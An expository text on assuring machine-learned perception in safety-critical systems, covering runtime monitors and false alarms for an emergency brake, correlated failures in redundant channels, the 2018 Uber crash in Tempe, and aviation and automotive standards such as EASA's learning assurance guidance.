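The monitor must overlook no more than one in 10,000 of the classifier's misses. The best result in the table, 99.8%, corresponds to overlooking 20 in 10,000, and it came from sensor data rather than images. With a monitor that caught 79% of misses, the car would fail to brake for 0.21% of obstacles, 2,100 times the limit.

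By the rule for failure-free tests, a monitor must catch about 30,000 misses without failing before engineers can claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99.99% of them. A classifier that misses 1% of obstacles produces that many misses in about three million obstacles, so the monitor needs as long a road test as the brake would have needed without a monitor. Engineers can shorten the test by staging or simulating misses, but they must show that these resemble the misses that occur on the road.

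The monitor must also avoid false alarms. Suppose it makes ten decisions a second and raises a false alarm once in a million decisions. In 1,000 hours of driving it makes 36 million decisions, so it triggers 36 unnecessary emergency stops. Over the same period the car meets 100 obstacles and the classifier misses one. If one unnecessary stop in a thousand causes a rear-end collision, false alarms cause 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour, which is 360 times the rate allowed in the example for missed brakings.

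In a hypothetical log from Salako and Muhammad, a monitor makes two misses and two false alarms in 50,000 decisions, so it is 99.992% accurate. At ten decisions a second, it would still raise a false alarm about every 42 minutes.

Engineers can reduce false alarms in several ways, but each has a drawback. A less sensitive threshold misses more real errors. Waiting for several alarms in a row delays the response, and at 20 metres per second, each second of delay uses up 20 metres of stopping distance. A recovery block runs a second classifier when the first one abstains and starts the fallback only if both abstain. This reduces unnecessary stops but can turn a safe abstention into an error. If the first classifier abstains on 20% of inputs and the second misclassifies 5% of those, the recovery block adds errors on 1% of all inputs.

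### Redundancy and shared failures

If a monitor can't catch enough errors, designers can instead add another complete channel, such as a second camera with its own classifier, and have the system brake if either channel detects an obstacle. If their misses were independent, two channels that each miss one obstacle in a thousand would both miss the same obstacle one time in a million, which would just meet the brake's limit.

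Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that affects both, such as glare or a gap in shared training data. Let *p* be each channel's miss rate and β the share of misses with a common cause. The probability that both channels miss is

$$\beta p+\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2=10^{-4}+8.1\times10^{-7}\approx1.01\times10^{-4}$$

Because the two channels share failures, their combined error rate is about 100 times higher than if they failed independently. A third channel with the same weakness would leave the rate at about 10⁻⁴. The second channel still reduces missed obstacles tenfold, but engineers can't calculate the combined rate by multiplying the two channels' error rates.

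*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) examined the assumption of independent failures for conventional software. The assumption is reasonable for physical faults in computers with separate housings and power supplies, but programming errors come from human reasoning, and separate teams may misunderstand the same difficult point.

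In the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They ran 27 versions of a program, all written to the same specification, on a million inputs each. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on no more than about 170 inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs and rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers' experiments confirmed this conclusion.

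Butler and Finelli show how much the estimated failure probability depends on assuming that programs fail independently. Suppose three programs vote, each fails once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second. The system fails when at least two programs are wrong at the same time. If the programs fail independently, the probability of a system failure in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about 10⁻².

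Tests cannot establish that programs in very reliable systems fail independently. In one of their examples, each program fails about once in 100,000 hours, so independence would imply that a given pair fails together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If the pair instead failed together once in 10⁷ hours, a 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer who took this result as proof of independence would greatly overestimate the system's reliability. Although tests can reveal that programs fail together too often, they cannot show that joint failures are rare enough to meet the strictest targets.

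Neural networks also share mistakes. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained were each wrong on about 24.1% of ordinary photographs, and two copies typically gave different answers for about a quarter of them. When exactly one of two copies is wrong, their answers differ, so this can happen on at most about 25% of photographs. Adding the two error rates gives 48.2% and counts the joint errors twice. Both copies must therefore be wrong on at least

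$$\frac{48.2\%-25\%}{2}=11.6\%$$

of the photographs. Independent errors would coincide on only 5.8%. When one copy is wrong, the other is also wrong at least 48% of the time.

These copies had the same design and training data, so they were especially likely to share mistakes. Khokhar and colleagues' network-attack results suggest that using different learning methods may not be enough. A decision tree, a random forest and XGBoost, another tree-based method, each had an error rate of 12.3%, with 2.6% remaining after the same input check. The three probably made the same mistakes, because the same kinds of attack were missing from their training data, but the matching figures do not prove this.

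Shared mistakes also weaken monitors that compare several networks. SPROUT's image version relied most on whether other networks agreed with the classifier, a measure that accounted for nearly half of the total influence. If all the networks overlook the same pedestrian, their agreement makes the wrong answer look trustworthy.

Sensors that work on different physical principles should share fewer failures. For example, darkness affects a camera but not a radar. But heavy rain can affect both a camera and a lidar, and a fault in the software that combines the sensors' data affects all of them.

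### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car under the control of Uber's driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, and its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed from the car's data how the software had interpreted these detections:

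| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
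| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The changing classifications made this worse, because whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It had several seconds of evidence that something was moving steadily towards the car's lane, but treated it as a new object after each change. A simple physical check that tracked the object regardless of its class could have detected the danger much earlier.

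When the software predicted a collision, the car was about 23 metres away and travelling at about 19 metres per second. Uber limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared, at which the car would have needed about 26 metres to stop. The car was therefore outside the set of states from which braking at that limit could have prevented the collision, although braking earlier or slowing down partially could still have helped.

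The software did not brake at that point either. Uber was concerned about false alarms and had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency manoeuvre, to give the software time to confirm the danger or the human operator time to take over. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact, the software sounded a warning and began to slow the car gently.

No independent automatic fallback was available. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, but Uber disabled it whenever the driving software was in control. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system active. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

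The operator, the only remaining fallback, had been looking at a phone and took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. Uber later removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's braking system on during automated driving, and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed.

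## What regulators and standards require of learned components

Nobody had to approve Uber's perception software before the test car drove on public roads in Tempe, but aircraft makers must convince a regulator that new software is safe before it flies. They do this using standards written for conventional programs, which regulators are still adapting to trained networks.

### Why the older standards fit badly

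Aircraft makers normally follow DO-178C, a software standard that European and US regulators accept. It ranks software by the harm a failure could do, from level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to level D, where the effects would be minor. Engineers write requirements, link each one to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and link every piece of code back to a requirement.

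In the emergency brake, the line of code that applies the brakes at 27 metres would trace to a requirement, but a weight of 0.031 in the middle of the classifier would not. Training produced that weight, it can affect the scores of almost any image, and no engineer can say what it is for.

Testers of conventional software also measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run, because code that no test reaches may do something nobody asked for. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, points out that a single test can give a neural network 100% coverage, because every input passes through all its units. Coverage therefore can't help testers find unintended behaviour in the network. The program that runs the network is less of a problem, since it is ordinary code with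 a clear requirement to compute a given function.

IEC 61508, the general standard behind the safety integrity levels, controls software errors mainly by prescribing development methods for each level. Its counterpart for cars, ISO 26262, has engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver can control it. Salako and Muhammad explain that ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. But when a classifier overlooks a wheelchair user, nothing has malfunctioned, because every unit has computed exactly what its weights specify.

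### The newer documents

ISO 21448 (2022) addresses this gap for cars. It covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but its sensors or algorithms are not good enough, and it lists emergency braking as one of the functions it applies to. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends both car standards to components that use AI. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, sets out how to examine the evidence behind a safety claim. Outside the car industry, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) describes how AI can fit into functional safety but contains no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to supply them.

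The most detailed guidance in aviation is a concept paper on machine learning from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. Its second issue, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue in June that adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present.

The concept papers are guidance, and EASA is still developing binding rules. It published its first proposal in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

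The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for learned components in aviation, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, its committee's web page, has since listed the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B.

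The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the joint standard focuses on how developers build a network rather than on how well the finished network performs.

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. It classes many AI safety components as high-risk and requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but it sets no maximum error rate. These requirements do not apply directly to aircraft and cars, but regulators have to take them into account when they write the rules for each industry. The deadlines for aircraft and cars therefore depend on those rules. EASA describes its 2025 proposal as a response to the Act. The Act does apply directly to medical devices such as insulin pumps. As adopted, it gave their makers until August 2027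 to comply, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone that date.

### What EASA asks about a learner's errors

EASA calls its approach learning assurance. The aim is to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the component performs well enough on new inputs. Several of EASA's requirements correspond to sources of error described in earlier sections.

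Developers must show that their data cover the component's operational design domain, which is all the conditions in which it is meant to work. One method EASA suggests is to divide those conditions into boxes and count the examples in each. For an emergency brake whose domain is described by six conditions, such as light, weather and type of obstacle, with five values for each, this gives 5⁶ = 15,625 boxes.

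EASA asks developers to evaluate performance for every pair of conditions, which in this example means only 375 combinations. A test set could cover every pair among wheelchair users, night and rain by including wheelchair users on dry nights, wheelchair users in daytime rain, and cars on rainy nights. It would not detect the failure of a classifier that fails only on wheelchair users on rainy nights.

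The data must also be representative, with each condition appearing in the same proportion as in operation. This can conflict with filling every box, because a representative sample contains very few examples of rare conditions. Engineers can collect extra rare cases and correct for the oversampling with importance sampling. For images, EASA acknowledges that nobody can list every possible background and that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work.

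**A generalisation guarantee.** Developers must give a numerical bound on the difference between a network's error in development and its error in operation. EASA cites the classical bound based on the VC dimension *d*. With *m* training examples and a probability of at least 1 − δ, the difference is less than

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2m/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

For a network with a VC dimension of one million, ten million examples give a generalization bound of 55 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take about 124 billion examples. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too large for neural networks and allows developers to derive a bound from a large, separate test set instead. If they then change the network because of its test results, they may need a new test set.

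**Robustness evidence.** Developers have to test the network with sensor noise, fog and snow, inputs from outside its intended conditions, and adversarial examples. They also have to analyse how much the trained network depends on chance, for example on its initial weights. This analysis addresses the problem that D'Amour and colleagues found in their 50 copies of ResNet-50. EASA calls formal methods promising for showing robustness but notes that they appear to be limited to local evaluations.

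EASA gives formal methods a larger role after training, when engineers convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer. Engineers must show that the conversion preserved the network's properties, and EASA expects this to require methods such as formal verification. EASA also says that graphics processors will need separate guidance, partly because the timing of their operations can vary.

Before a system enters service, developers must decide what data to record during operation and which results would show that their assumptions no longer hold. Once it is in service, they can use this data to update the safety analysis. EASA does not yet accept components that continue to learn in service, since the network in use would no longer be the one that developers tested.

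### Where the required error rate comes from

EASA does not set one maximum error rate for all learned components. When a safety assessment needs numbers, developers must convert the network's measured performance into a conservative estimate of its failure rate and compare that with the rate the system can tolerate. EASA acknowledges that relating machine learning probabilities to those used in safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

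The emergency brake can illustrate the procedure, although EASA does not regulate cars. Suppose the classifier misses 3 of 10,000 obstacles in an independent test. With 95% confidence, its true miss rate is below about 7.8 in 10,000. At one encounter every ten hours, this gives

$$0.1\times7.8\times10^{-4}=7.8\times10^{-5}\text{ missed obstacles per hour}$$

which is about 780 times the tolerable rate. EASA's advice for such a case is to find a stronger bound by restricting the learning process further, or to change the design of the system. Adding a radar that misses no more than one in 1,000 of the obstacles the classifier misses would reduce the rate to 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, just within the limit of 10⁻⁷. EASA warns that engineers must check that redundant parts really do have uncorrelated errors.

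Developers also have to look at the conditions in which the errors occur. If all three misses happened at night, the developers could exclude night driving from the operational design domain or add a sensor that works in the dark.

The FAA similarly expects each applicant to set requirements for the network's expected error and for the statistical confidence in its output, then to show that the finished system meets them.

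### A safety case for the emergency brake

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a claim such as "the car fails to brake for an obstacle at most once in ten million hours" into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. The table continues the illustrative example of a car that brakes if either the classifier or the radar reports an obstacle.

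| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops in time if either channel reports the obstacle in time | Proof of the braking rule | The brakes slow the car by at least 8 m/s², and the obstacle is stationary |
| The software carries out the braking rule | Proof or conventional verification of the code | The computer works correctly |
| The classifier misses at most 7.8 obstacles in 10,000 | Test with 10,000 encounters | Test encounters are like those on the road |
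| The radar misses at most 1 in 1,000 of those | Staged tests | Staged cases are like real ones |
| Conditions have not changed since the tests | Monitoring in operation | Engineers find out about misses that cause no crash |

The test results can be combined with the proof only if the tests count a miss exactly when the proof's assumption fails. The proof assumes that the obstacle is reported while the car can still stop, with a measured distance that is at most *b* metres too long. If the testers counted a miss only when the classifier never detected the obstacle, a classifier that first recognised a pedestrian 15 metres ahead would pass the test, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second would hit the pedestrian at about 13 metres per second. EASA similarly recommends measuring error in quantities that reflect the hazard.

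The two sensors together miss 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ of obstacles, and the brake's limit is 10⁻⁶. This leaves 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter for everything else, including brake faults and wet roads. If one encounter in 100,000 involved a pedestrian who stepped out too close for the car to stop, these cases alone would amount to ten times the limit. The safety case must either count them or state that its claim excludes them.

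If each sensor's test gives 95% confidence, the two results together have at least 90%. The radar claim is harder to support because testing it requires roughly 3,000 classifier misses, which would take ten million encounters on the road to collect. Engineers would therefore have to stage these misses and defend the assumption in the table.

Local robustness proofs could also support the claim that slight sensor noise does not change the classifier's answer for the images tested. They would not lower the figure of 7.8 in 10,000, which already includes errors caused by ordinary noise.

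Salako and Muhammad point to Assurance 2.0, an approach to safety cases in which engineers also record defeaters, meaning reasons an argument might fail. For the brake, one defeater would be that glare affects the camera in the same places that metal barriers cause radar errors. The engineers would have to test for this or lower their confidence in the result.

### What regulators have accepted so far

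Approvals in aviation have started with functions that can do little harm. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose it as a trial because it is level D and the pilot always makes the decision. The FAA and Collins agreed on the evidence that would show compliance, including a description of the intended operating conditions, the training data and the test results. Approving a product for use in an aircraft is a separate step.

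The altitude network is also an unusually easy case because the original algorithm can supply a reference answer for a new input, as the lookup table did for the collision-avoidance networks. EASA treats such networks as an exception and allows developers to test them entirely on data from an accurate model. A pedestrian detector has no algorithm to imitate, so its developers need real images and human labels.

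In Europe, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said in October 2024 that the framework would allow a first assistance system to be certified in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). EASA's paper for a September conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) describes its guidance, research and proposed rules but does not mention a certified system. EASA's concept paper initially excludes learned components at levels A and B, and limits those trained without labels to level D. Developers cannot obtain a lower level for a network by arguing that it is only a small part of a larger system.

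Cars rely much more on learned components, with less prior approval. Waymo's cars use learned perception and carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so a perception error can be fatal. In the United States, carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, so a company can deploy a perception network on public roads without first showing a federal regulator a bound on its error rate.

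### Proof or comparison with human drivers

Some people want regulators to wait for stronger evidence about how learned components work before approving them. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace their decisions. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it also says that the label "AI" does not justify less control or understanding. EASA's exclusion of levels A and B similarly restricts the use of learned components. The argument for waiting is strongest in aviation, where existing systems are already very safe and a new component could easily make them less so.

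A demand for complete proof would keep learned perception out of critical systems indefinitely. The National Academies judge that verification methods are orders of magnitude behind current perception models, and that existing methods cannot feasibly be scaled to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models. Faster verifiers would not be enough, because nobody can write the specification for perception. It would be more practical to demand proofs of the parts that have a specification, such as the braking rule and the fallback, together with measured limits on the classifier's errors.

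The opposing view is that a learned system should be allowed as soon as it causes less harm than the people it replaces, because human drivers continue to kill people during any delay. If a system would cut deaths by 20% where it is used, delaying it by a year fails to prevent a fifth of that year's deaths there, even if nobody can explain the system's remaining errors.

Whether a system improves safety depends on whether it replaces the driver or only helps. Suppose that drivers fail to brake for one obstacle in 10,000, and that an automatic brake misses one in 100. As a replacement for the driver, the brake would be 100 times worse. As a backup, with one obstacle every ten hours, it would reduce missed brakings from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ per hour if its misses were independent of the driver's. In practice, both detect less at night, and drivers may pay less attention once they trust the brake. False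 alarms would also matter more for a backup, because the driver would have handled nearly all of those situations safely.

A comparison with people also depends on which people are included. The average for human drivers includes those who are drunk or asleep, so a car could beat the average and still be worse than a sober, attentive driver. An average can hide a shift in who gets hurt. A car that caused half as many deaths overall might still hit wheelchair users more often than human drivers do, and a regulator would have to decide whether to accept that.

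The main practical difficulty is that a convincing comparison needs a large fleet, which must be on the road before the evidence exists. Salako and Muhammad cite work on a staged approach, in which a company starts with limited use and expands only when failure-free driving supports a cautious prediction for the next stage. This limits the harm if the system is worse than expected. The approach suits cars better than airliners, because car crashes are common enough for a fleet's record to reveal a change in safety within a few years, while failures of an airliner's critical systems are far too rare.
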